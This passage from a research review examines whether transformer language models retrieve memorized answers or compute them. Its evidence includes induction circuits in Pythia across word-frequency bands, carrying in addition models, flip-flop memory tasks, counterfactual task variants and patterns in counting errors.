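| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Share of gain that transferred |
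|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Connections "specific" to rare words helped almost as much with common words, and vice versa. The gains on a circuit's own band are as large as the gap between the shared connections and the complete circuits, so the test in effect compares how complete circuits perform on their own band and on other bands. In the 410-million-parameter model, the circuits averaged 96% on their own band and 95% on the others.

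The connections common to all five conditions were not enough for full accuracy, especially in the largest model. But connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues also identified heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as an induction head should. The largest model had 25 of these heads, all in the part of the circuit that every condition shared.

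The result of such a test depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in a circuit, including those the method discarded. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections shared by all conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. This practice can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete and hide real differences between circuits.

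They also used activation patching across bands, copying the activation at the final position of a prompt made of words from one band into a prompt made of words from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Patching between bands succeeded about as often as patching within a band, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

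This is good evidence that the models represent rare and common answers in a compatible form. It is weaker evidence about how they find those answers, because the patch worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the copied word.

### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

Finding no difference is weak evidence if the method would have missed a real one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case in which they knew that two mechanisms existed.

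They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. Under the first cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give the last token's partner from a fixed table it had memorized in training. This report classes the copying task as computation and the table task as retrieval. If the prompt contains "river lamp" and ends with "river", and the table pairs "river" with "stone", the right answer is "lamp" under the first cue and "stone" under the second.

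Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check whether the two rules depended on different parts of the model. In six models, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers. Switching off the parts of these later layers that process one position at a time had the opposite effect.

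ACDC and the transfer tests then found a clear difference in all six:

| Comparison | Average overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% of accuracy kept on new data |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | −5.6% of the gain |

Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas 81% to 97% of the gain transferred between frequency bands. The two transfer results measure slightly different things, but the contrast is clear enough to show that the method can distinguish copying from recall when the two are well separated in the model.

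However, the control is a much easier case than a pretrained language model, because its two rules gave different answers and relied on largely separate parts of a four-layer network. If Pythia used slightly different versions of one mechanism for rare and common words, or combined copying with some other process, the same tests might not detect it.

### The same test on agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement. The prompts had the form "The dog near the cars", and the model had to prefer "is" to "are", or the reverse when the subject was plural. The researchers took the nouns from different frequency bands but could match only three of the bands for word length.

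Circuits from different bands again differed in their connections, but overall they overlapped about as much as repeated runs on the same band. Between 94% and 99% of the gain from band-specific connections transferred. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did about as well as the full circuits. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger this time, so the larger circuits for rare words in the copying task do not reflect a general rule.

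This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in BERT, which seemed to apply one agreement rule but to misread rare verbs. The evidence from Pythia is narrower because the possible answers were always "is" and "are", two of the most common verbs in English, and the researchers did not repeat the patching experiment on this task.

### How much of the copying gradient comes from frequency?

The two studies disagree about how much frequency affects accuracy. Niu and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly with frequency in Pythia models of every size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used matched words and found this only in the smallest of their five models, whose accuracy rose from 30.1% on the rarest band to 67.0% on the most common. The other four models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band.

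| | Niu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Everything in each range, including word pieces, numbers and symbols | Whole lowercase words, matched for length |
| Measure of frequency | Position in the tokenizer's vocabulary | Count in the Pile |
| Rarest tokens | No lower limit | Nearly 400,000 occurrences |
| Significant effect on accuracy | All model sizes | Only 70 million parameters |

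The kind of token probably explains part of the earlier gradient. Only about 54% of the tokens that Pythia saw in training are whole English-style words, while a third are word pieces and the rest are mostly numbers, punctuation and mixtures. Niu and colleagues also found that models copied common whole words better than tokens from any range of the vocabulary, including the first thousand. If frequency were all that mattered, models should have copied those first thousand tokens at least as well.

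Whole words may be easier for models to copy because models can copy them in two ways. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have a second kind of induction head, called a concept induction head, which copies words as units. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token. Concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model tends to hold information about the whole word.

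When Feucht and colleagues disabled the ordinary induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy lists of English words after either change. A real word may therefore have a backup route that a fragment or symbol lacks. However, the separation was weaker for single-token words, and the results from disabling ordinary induction heads were less clear in Pythia.

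Some tokens also had very little training, because a vocabulary can contain strings that hardly ever occur in the training text. Feucht and colleagues avoided these by shuffling the tokens of real documents, but sampling evenly from ranges of the vocabulary does not exclude them.

Still, the matched experiment does not rule out an effect of frequency on accuracy in larger models. Its rarest words were common enough for a model to learn their embeddings well, and accuracy was close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences between frequency bands. The three largest models did have some gap between bands, which narrowed when the prompt included two worked examples.

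The accuracies from the two studies are also hard to compare. The 160-million-parameter model copied whole words about half the time in one study and at least 92.9% of the time in the other. Word frequency can hardly explain such a large difference, since both tests used ordinary English words. The studies used sequences of different lengths, and other details of the set-up may have mattered too.

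The obvious next test would use only whole words but include much rarer ones. Pythia's vocabulary has only 11 suitable lowercase words that occur fewer than about 110,000 times, too few to fill one prompt. So researchers would have to make ordinary words rare by removing them from the training text, as Wei and colleagues did with verbs.

### Reliability and mechanism

Higher accuracy on common words shows that frequency affects how reliably a model gets the answer, but not that it changes the mechanism. The smallest Pythia model was more than twice as accurate on the most common words as on the rarest, yet patching succeeded 46.6% of the time both within and between frequency bands. This test therefore gave no sign that the model represented rare words differently.

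The larger models show that frequency can affect processing even when it barely affects accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, to see where the final prediction emerged. It emerged 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare words. The delay was longest in the largest model, although that model copied words from every frequency band well. The researchers do not know what causes the delay. A weaker match for rare words could slow copying, but they found no difference in embedding size that would explain it.

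The circuits may also be slightly specialized, since they did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band than on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to how they removed connections, because the advantage vanished when they set activations to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt. But setting activations to zero reduced the three largest models almost to chance, so little advantage could have appeared there even if one existed. When they used average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but only 66% of the gain transferred in the largest model. Their main test could also have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

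The bands could also differ at a finer level than these circuits describe. ACDC keeps or discards a connection for all positions in the prompt at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions without their circuits differing. A further check showed slight differences of this kind. A single head can also respond to many features of its input, and rare and common words could depend on different ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to a study of another task in which the same head carried different signals depending on how the prompt was worded. Comparing connections may therefore not show whether two circuits compute the same thing.

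## Steps of an algorithm that training rarely exercises

A copying circuit goes through the same steps for every word, but other procedures have steps that most inputs don't require. In column addition, 23 + 45 requires no carry, while 555 + 446 requires a carry that travels through every column. A step is rarely used if only a small share of training inputs require it. A model that has had little practice at such a step may compute most answers correctly and still fail whenever an input requires it.

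### A carry that travels

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Training used fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible problems, and the model still answered new ones well.

The model wrote its answers from left to right, as language models do, which makes carrying harder. People add from the right because carries move to the left. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) proves that any method that writes the leftmost digit first needs every digit of both numbers before it can start. A method that writes the rightmost digit first needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step.

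Quirke and Barez worked out how the model finds a digit in the middle of the answer. It has three attention heads, and each looks at a different column:

- One head adds the two digits in the answer digit's own column and keeps only the last digit of the result.
- Another checks whether the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The third checks whether the column after that sums to 10 or more.

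The rest of the layer combines these results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the model has stored the correct digit for each, though they did not test this. In their ablations on problems without carries, removing the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

This procedure fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that each sum to 9. In 555 + 446, the units sum to 11 and start a carry. The tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the carry passes through both, and the right answer is 1001. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), a follow-up to the first paper, reports that the one-layer model answers 0901.

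We can calculate how rare such problems are. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and start a carry, and 10 sum to exactly 9 and pass one on. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and then passes through at least *k* more is therefore 0.45 × 0.1^*k*:

| Columns the carry passes through | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 or more | 45% |
| 1 or more | 4.5% |
| 2 or more | 0.45% |
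| 3 or more | 0.045% |

In a five-digit sum, a carry can start in any of three columns and still pass through two more, so about 3 × 0.45% = 1.35% of random sums contain a carry that the procedure cannot handle. Quirke and colleagues tested a one-layer model on a million problems, and it got 1.26% of them wrong. If the problems were random, the model probably failed on nearly all the sums with such a carry and on almost no others. A model can therefore be about 99% accurate and still be unable to solve a whole class of problems.

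The answer 0901 does not quite fit this account. Looking two columns to the right would give 0001, while looking only one column over gives 0901. But a model that always looked only one column over would get about 17% of random five-digit sums wrong, so the model's actual error rate supports the original description.

### More practice or more layers?

The model's failure may not be due to long carries being rare in its training data. Quirke and Barez had already added extra problems with long carries to speed up training, and the model still failed on them. The follow-up paper lists several changes that did not lower the loss, including adding even more of these problems and using more attention heads in the single layer. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. However, another part of the same paper says the extra problems did lower the loss, so it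 is unclear how much they contributed.

The number of layers matters. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small transformers on 30% of all three-digit sums below 1,000. The one-layer models never reached perfect accuracy, but all the two-layer models did. In the two-layer models, the first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determined which columns needed a carried one, and the last part of that layer added it.

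Kruthoff also switched off the last part of the second layer, which removed the step that adds the carried one but left the other steps working. The models still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carried one, their answer was usually exactly one too low.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. One model had a single layer, for comparison, and the others had two to four. The researchers made 60% of the training problems harder. For addition, they changed some digits of one number so that more columns summed to 9. In a test of a million problems, 29 of the 46 models made fewer than ten errors.

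The accurate models solve long carries by sorting columns into three groups. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does. A column whose digits sum to 9 is uncertain, because it produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, so the hundreds depend on the tens, and the tens depend on the units. The units sum to 11 and produce a carry, so the tens and hundreds do too.

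An automated search found the same set of steps, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. The models differed in which attention heads did each step and how many heads shared the work. In one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 parts of the circuit and replaced the activations of the other 104 with their averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy on addition. When they kept 48 random parts instead, the model lost all of its accuracy.

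They also used activation patching on four models, much like the test with 27 + 15 described at the start. When they replaced the activations that held the deciding carry with those from a problem where that carry was different, only the answer digit that depended on the carry changed. Swaps between problems with the same carry did not change it. These models therefore computed the carry and used it to produce their answers.

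The one-layer model also computed its answers, and its error rate was 1.26% because it could not perform one step. The later models had both more layers and more training, so their improvement does not show how much of that failure came from the step being rare.

#### Changing only the practice

Lee and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing only the training data. They trained a six-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of up to three digits and tested it on other sums. About 14% of random three-digit sums have three carries, while 36% have one. The researchers compared training on a random sample, on a sample with more short sums, and on a sample that also had equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries. The table gives accuracy in percent.

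| Training sample | No carry | One carry | Two carries | Three carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.88 | 98.61 | 98.74 | 94.98 |
| More short sums | 98.87 | 98.64 | 98.13 | 95.93 |
| More short sums, balanced carries | 98.38 | 97.56 | 99.02 | 98.22 |

Balancing the carries in the training data cut the error rate on sums with three carries from 4.1% to 1.8%. Accuracy on sums with one carry, which had become rarer, fell by about a point. The network had not seen any of the test sums, so the improvement came from practice at carrying. Accuracy on sums with two carries rose even though they had become rarer too, so frequency does not explain every number in the table.

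### Rare inputs that need only common steps

A rare kind of input does not always need a step that training rarely exercises. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to write sums in the usual order or in reverse, units first. They added markers to help the models match up the digits, then tested the models on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry. Both the numbers and the carries were longer than any in training.

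The models that wrote the units first mostly solved these problems once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits, while those that wrote in the usual order solved none. When the units come first, the model needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one, so a carry through 50 columns repeats a step that appears in nearly every long sum in training. In the usual order, the model has to work out the entire chain of carries before it writes the first digit, and random sums almost never contain long chains.

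Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data so that carries of every length were equally common. The models that wrote in the usual order then also learned to solve longer problems. Their design had not changed, so the rarity of long carries in the earlier training data was at least part of the reason they had failed.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a smaller difference between the two orders. Its models first learned sums of up to 10 digits and then trained on their own answers to longer ones. They had never seen a carry through 20 columns, but on such sums they were still almost perfect in reverse order and 80% correct in the usual order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tested models that wrote in reverse order on sums where every column produced the largest possible carry. These models were also mostly accurate,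 though less so when adding three or four numbers.

If we counted only how often each problem appears, these sums would seem equally rare in both orders. To predict where a model will fail, we need to know which steps it uses.

### Remembering a single bit

Carrying is one example of the general task of keeping a piece of information until it is needed. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest version of this task. A flip-flop string is a list of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" means remember the bit that follows, "ignore" means disregard it, and "read" means output the last bit written. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 1.

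The strings had 256 instructions. In training, 10% of these were writes, 10% were reads and 80% were ignores. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contained no write was therefore

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

For one of the tests, Liu and colleagues raised the share of ignores to 98%, which left 1% for writes. The chance became

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The test used the same rule as training, but long gaps between writes were about 14,000 times as common. Strings this long almost never repeat, so the models could not have retrieved their answers.

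On new strings of the kind used in training, the transformers appeared to be perfect. On strings with long gaps they made occasional errors, and the error rate varied widely between training runs. They also made errors on strings with only 10% ignores. Distance cannot explain these errors, because the last write was usually close by. But the model has to pick the latest of about 115 writes in such a string, compared with about 26 in a training string.

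An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training data. It handles 100 ignores by leaving its memory unchanged at each one, a step that training exercises constantly. A transformer has to find the relevant write among everything earlier in the string. As with addition in reverse order, whether a rare input requires a poorly trained step depends on the procedure.

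Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the transformer's search can fail. First, attention becomes diluted as the number of positions grows. In the earlier invented example of an induction head, the right position got 88% of the attention against 20 others, but it would get only 37% against 250. Second, a head can attend strongly to the wrong write. Training the models to focus their attention more sharply cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but some remained.

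#### What more practice did

The most effective remedy was to train on the rare kinds of string. Liu and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer on an even mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% ignores. It then made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and in 6 of 25 training runs they found no errors. More of the original data, longer training and larger networks also helped, but by orders of magnitude less.

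This is stronger evidence about frequency than the improvement in the addition models, because the network stayed the same. Lack of capacity cannot explain the original errors, because Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can represent the task perfectly. The difficulty lies in learning to do it reliably. *PaTH Attention* (2025) gives a similar proof for two layers of a modified kind of attention, but neither proof shows that training will find the solution. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) still describes transformers as frequently failing the task, though it cites the 2023 results for this.

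### When the missing step is the last one

Most networks are hard to read, so researchers have to infer which step went wrong. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied transformers whose restricted design allows their computations to be converted into Python code. One task was to replace each number in a list with how many times it appears, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists contained up to seven numbers, drawn from six possible values.

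One program got every list in its test sample right, but a search for errors found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, giving 6 at every position instead of 7. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but could not output "7", because no training example had that answer and the program had no label for it. Only one in 46,656 random lists of seven numbers repeats a single value throughout, so a random sample could easily miss the problem.

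The researchers then checked another model of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists. It failed on 42: all six lists with seven copies of a value and 36 of the 216 lists with six copies. The missing label explains only the failures on lists with seven copies, since the model could output "6".

Five new versions of the model, trained with many more examples of high counts, made no errors on any possible list. For this task, the training data had lacked only a few rare cases.

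#### Extra hard cases can make things worse

The same approach mostly failed for sorting. With ordinary training data, five models failed on an average of 11 out of 19,530 possible lists. When 45% of the training examples had many copies of the same value, the models sorted all the longest lists of identical numbers correctly, but the average number of failures rose to 48. With 30%, it rose to 230. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke suspect that repeated hard examples had displaced varied ordinary ones. When they added hard cases and kept the ordinary examples, one of five models made no errors, but the average was still 15 failures.

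Hard examples can also teach a model the wrong procedure. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide which points in a network are connected by a path. Two-layer models were almost perfect on new random networks like those in training. But on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got all the connections right.

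The reason involves the number of layers. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can follow paths of up to 3^*L* links, because each layer can join three stretches of path it has already found. Two layers can follow nine links, which is enough for a chain of ten points. But the random networks in training sometimes contained longer paths, which the model could not follow, so it could reduce its loss on them only by guessing. A useful guess is that two points are probably connected if each has many links. This works on most random networks, but it ignores the paths.

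When Ye and colleagues removed networks with overly long paths from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers learned to handle the separate chains. Leaving in a small share of these networks did little harm in the simplified model, but removing too many also did harm. A one-layer model can follow three links, but one trained only on paths of up to two links did not learn to do so.

This may help explain why extra practice with long carries did not fix the one-layer addition model. More examples of a rare step help only if the model can perform it. Otherwise, they may strengthen a shortcut. The shortcut here computes the wrong thing, but it is still computation rather than retrieval, because the model applies it to networks it has never seen.

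### Does accuracy follow the step or the input?

A model that retrieves should do best on problems it has often seen, while one that computes should do best on problems whose steps it has often practised. We can tell them apart by choosing problems on which these predictions differ. The table compares a model that retrieves with one that computes but has not learned long carries.

| Problem | The problem itself | Steps needed | Retrieves | Computes without long carries |
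|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30 | Common | Common | Right | Right |
| 999 + 1 | Common | Includes a long carry | Right | Wrong |
| 3,642 + 2,135 | Almost certainly unseen | Common | Wrong | Right |
| 3,642 + 6,358 | Almost certainly unseen | Includes a long carry | Wrong | Wrong |

The two middle rows are the most useful because the predictions are opposite. But a real model may retrieve a stored answer to 999 + 1 and compute the rest, and it would then get both rows right.

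Comparing nearly identical problems also helps. Changing one digit of 3,642 + 6,358 gives 3,642 + 6,458. Both sums have four carries and five-digit answers. In the first, a carry starts in the units and passes through three columns that sum to 9. In the second, the hundreds sum to 10 and start their own carry, so no carry passes through more than one column that sums to 9. If a model reliably gets sums like the second right and sums like the first wrong, the long carry is the likely cause. Testing strong current models this way would require much longer numbers, because they make too few errors on sums this short.

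Comparing error rates on problems with and without a difficult step is more useful than only counting the errors that involve it, because most problems may involve the step. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all of its models' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But more than 98% of random 20-digit sums also meet that condition.

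Even then, long carries are harder as well as rarer, so a lower score on them does not show that their rarity in training caused the errors. The best evidence comes from changing how often a step appears in training while keeping the network and the test the same, as Lee and colleagues did with carries and Liu and colleagues did with flip-flop strings. If accuracy improves on problems that were not in the training data, the model has become better at the step. For a large language model, this experiment usually means further training, because few researchers can afford to train one from scratch.

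The test also depends on choosing the right steps. A model that adds in reverse order may show no drop in accuracy on long carries, because a long carry is not a separate step for that model. If accuracy does not follow the frequency of a step, the model may be retrieving answers or computing them in a way the experimenter has not thought of.

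## Tests on the model's answers: new combinations, altered problems and kinds of error

Comparing a model's accuracy on whole problems with its accuracy on the individual steps requires only its answers. Several other tests also require only answers, so anyone can run them on a model whose parameters and training text are secret, though each can give misleading results.

### New combinations of familiar rules

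As in the two-by-two design, a model that retrieves should fail on combinations missing from its training text, while a model that computes should do about as well on them as on familiar ones. Researchers can keep combinations of rules out of the training text, as well as pairs of numbers or words.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on chains of two operations, using numbers from 0 to 63. The operations worked on binary digits. XOR, for example, writes a 1 wherever two numbers differ, and OR writes a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. The model received five numbers and had to work out which operations linked the first four. If the input was 13, 6, 18, 27 and 32, it had to proceed like this:

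- 13 XOR 6 is 11, and 11 OR 18 is 27. No other pair of operations gives 27, so the operations are XOR and then OR.
- The second operation also applies to the fifth number, and 11 OR 32 is 43.

Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray held out each pair in turn, trained models on the other 48, and tested them on the missing one. The models averaged 41.8%. Kernel regression, the best of the comparison methods that estimate an answer from similar training examples, averaged 4.3%.

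The scores behind this average range from 9.2% to 73.2%. XOR followed by OR was the easiest pair, and pairs of similar operations, such as OR and AND, were among the hardest. Kernel regression is also a weak baseline. Another method first worked out a table for each operation from the training chains, then tried every pair of tables. It scored at least 99% on all seven pairs for which Gray gives results. The training data therefore contained almost everything the transformers needed, but they failed to learn much of it.

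The same models got 88% to 94% right on new examples of the 48 familiar pairs. If we take 91% as typical, the earlier formula for the share of stored answers gives (0.91 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 85%. That estimate must be wrong, because each pair of operations allows about 16.8 million inputs and training contained only about 3,000 of them, so the models were computing on the familiar pairs too. They had probably learned part of the procedure separately for each pair, or had learned to treat every pair as one they had seen. A gap in accuracy between seen and unseen combinations can therefore make a model appear to retrieve far more than it does.

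Gray ran another experiment to rule out the possibility that the model was guessing new combinations from their resemblance to familiar ones. It used rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. Gray never trained the model directly on the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so a guess based on the most similar patterns is always wrong. The model could learn the missing outcome only through the further mistakes that an error there caused in later rows. Only 8 of 80 short training runs succeeded. Gray then ran longer training for the six missing patterns that had failed every time, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

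### Altered versions of familiar problems

Another test alters a familiar problem so that its answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 paper, predicts that a model that has memorized the answer will keep giving it after a small change in meaning, but may fail if only the wording changes. A model that reasons should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

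Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They gave GPT-4 and three other models of the time altered versions of 11 tasks. One task was two-digit addition in bases other than 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine, and 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Other tasks used chess with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0.

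The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues also checked that a model had understood the new condition by asking simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its errors. On addition problems, providing up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

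Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They also wrote that reasoning and reciting can coexist, because models that did better on the original tasks generally did better on the altered ones too.

The drop could also come from a procedure that has had too little training. Adding in base 9 takes the same steps as adding in base 10, except that columns carry at nine. Almost every carry in ordinary text happens at ten, so models get little training in carrying at nine. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues call this a memorization-like effect, but more training in carrying in the common bases would produce it too.

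An altered task can also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues give the example of finding a note in a melody whose key has been changed. Musicians often recall the note in the original key and then convert it, which adds a step.

A model can also pass an altered task by doing the original one. In about 24% of two-digit sums in base 9, no column adds up to nine or more, so a model that added in base 10 would still be right. The test should use only sums whose answers differ between the two bases.

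#### Which answer replaces the right one

A model's wrong answers are better evidence of why its accuracy dropped than the size of the drop. If a model gives the original problem's answer to the altered problem, recall is a likely cause. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese, each made up of an original and a subtly altered version. The accuracy of leading models often fell by more than 60 percentage points on the altered versions. When the change made a problem impossible to solve, some models, including DeepSeek-R1, detected this in fewer than 10% of cases.

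A solution template that works with any numbers is a procedure, so a model that applies one to the wrong problem is still computing, although the paper describes these models as reciting templates. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also describes models as reciting, because their accuracy fell when a problem's premise contradicted what they had learned. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 36.0%. To support the claim that they were reciting, we would need to know how many of the wrong answers would have been right in the real world.

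#### Helping with one step

We can also find out why accuracy drops by helping the model with the step that may be causing the errors. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, did this with letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n", because the last letter moves one place along the scrambled alphabet in both cases.

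GPT-4 did worse than people on these puzzles, and other researchers had taken similar results as evidence that it solved ordinary ones by relying on their similarity to its training text. Webb and colleagues suspected that it had trouble counting letter positions. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it typically used the code to find the positions. It then did about as well as people, which showed that it could find the pattern but could not reliably count along the alphabet without code.

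*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, which had 684,596 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, had 2,028 repositories. Its eight commands move along a strip of memory and change the numbers in it.

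A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave models more tools. They could edit files, run code any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the five languages. For Brainfuck, it often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, and it solved 79 of the 80 problems. When it had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29.

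The two studies differ in several ways, so they don't show how much each tool helped. The second study's direct comparison is clearer because it kept the tools and banned only the generating programs. GPT-5.4 could work out how to solve the problems but had trouble writing long programs in Brainfuck.

### What wrong answers look like

A model's wrong answers can be evidence of how it produced them. The table gives three possible wrong answers to 24 × 18 (the correct answer is 432).

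| Wrong answer | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| 456 | The model retrieved the answer to 24 × 19 |
| 402 | The model lost the carried 3 when multiplying 24 by 8 |
| 400 | The model guessed a round number |

A model that retrieves should often give the answer to a neighbouring problem, while a model that computes should make errors that a single failed step can explain. But an answer of 456 to 24 × 18 fits both explanations, because the model could have retrieved the product of 24 and 19, or misread 18 as 19 and multiplied correctly. Addition can help distinguish them. If the model misreads 18, it should also tend to answer 43 when asked for 24 + 18, whereas a mix-up between stored products should not affect addition.

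Some matches will also happen by chance. One whole number in twelve is a multiple of 24 or 18, so about 8% of random wrong answers would look like neighbours. GPT-J-6B's answer of 462 for 23 × 18, the error described at the start, fits neither pattern well, because it is not a multiple of 23 or 18 and two of its three digits are wrong. A single error is weak evidence, so the test needs hundreds of them.

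Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, collected many errors on a task where retrieval is very unlikely. They asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a long row of "a"s separated by commas. Once the rows became too long, the errors followed two patterns. Some answers were off by a fixed round amount, often 100, and others were round numbers unrelated to the true count.

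In the first pattern, the wrong answer still reflects most of the count. Of 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made on long rows, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers was still right. Similar errors appeared when it wrote the number in words, so it was not just dropping a digit. The round numbers look more like the effect of an output prior.

A model can also work through the steps correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a small reasoning model's attempt to add 66 and 50 in base 7. The model correctly added 6 and 0 in the units column to get 6. In the next column, it added 6 and 5 to get 11, which is one seven and four left over, so it wrote 4 and carried 1. These steps give 146, but the response ends with 116, the answer in base 10. The model may have retrieved 116 or computed it in base 10. A test that scored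 only the final answer would have missed the correct steps.

### How errors grow with length

If a model repeats the same step *n* times and gets it right each time with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, then

accuracy = *q*ⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability *q* = 0.98, its accuracy is 82% after 10 steps, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. If a model retrieves answers, its accuracy should depend on whether it has stored the problem, regardless of the number of steps. Accuracy should then collapse at the length where problems become too numerous to appear in the training text.

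But a sudden collapse does not always mean retrieval. Under the formula, accuracy falls from 80% to 20% only when a problem becomes about seven times as long. In Dai and Fan's counting task, a typical model's accuracy fell that far when the row grew by only about a tenth of the longest length it could usually count. The median model could count 50 items and the best 627. These models seem to have a procedure that works up to a limit and then breaks down. The limit also depended on the symbols. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

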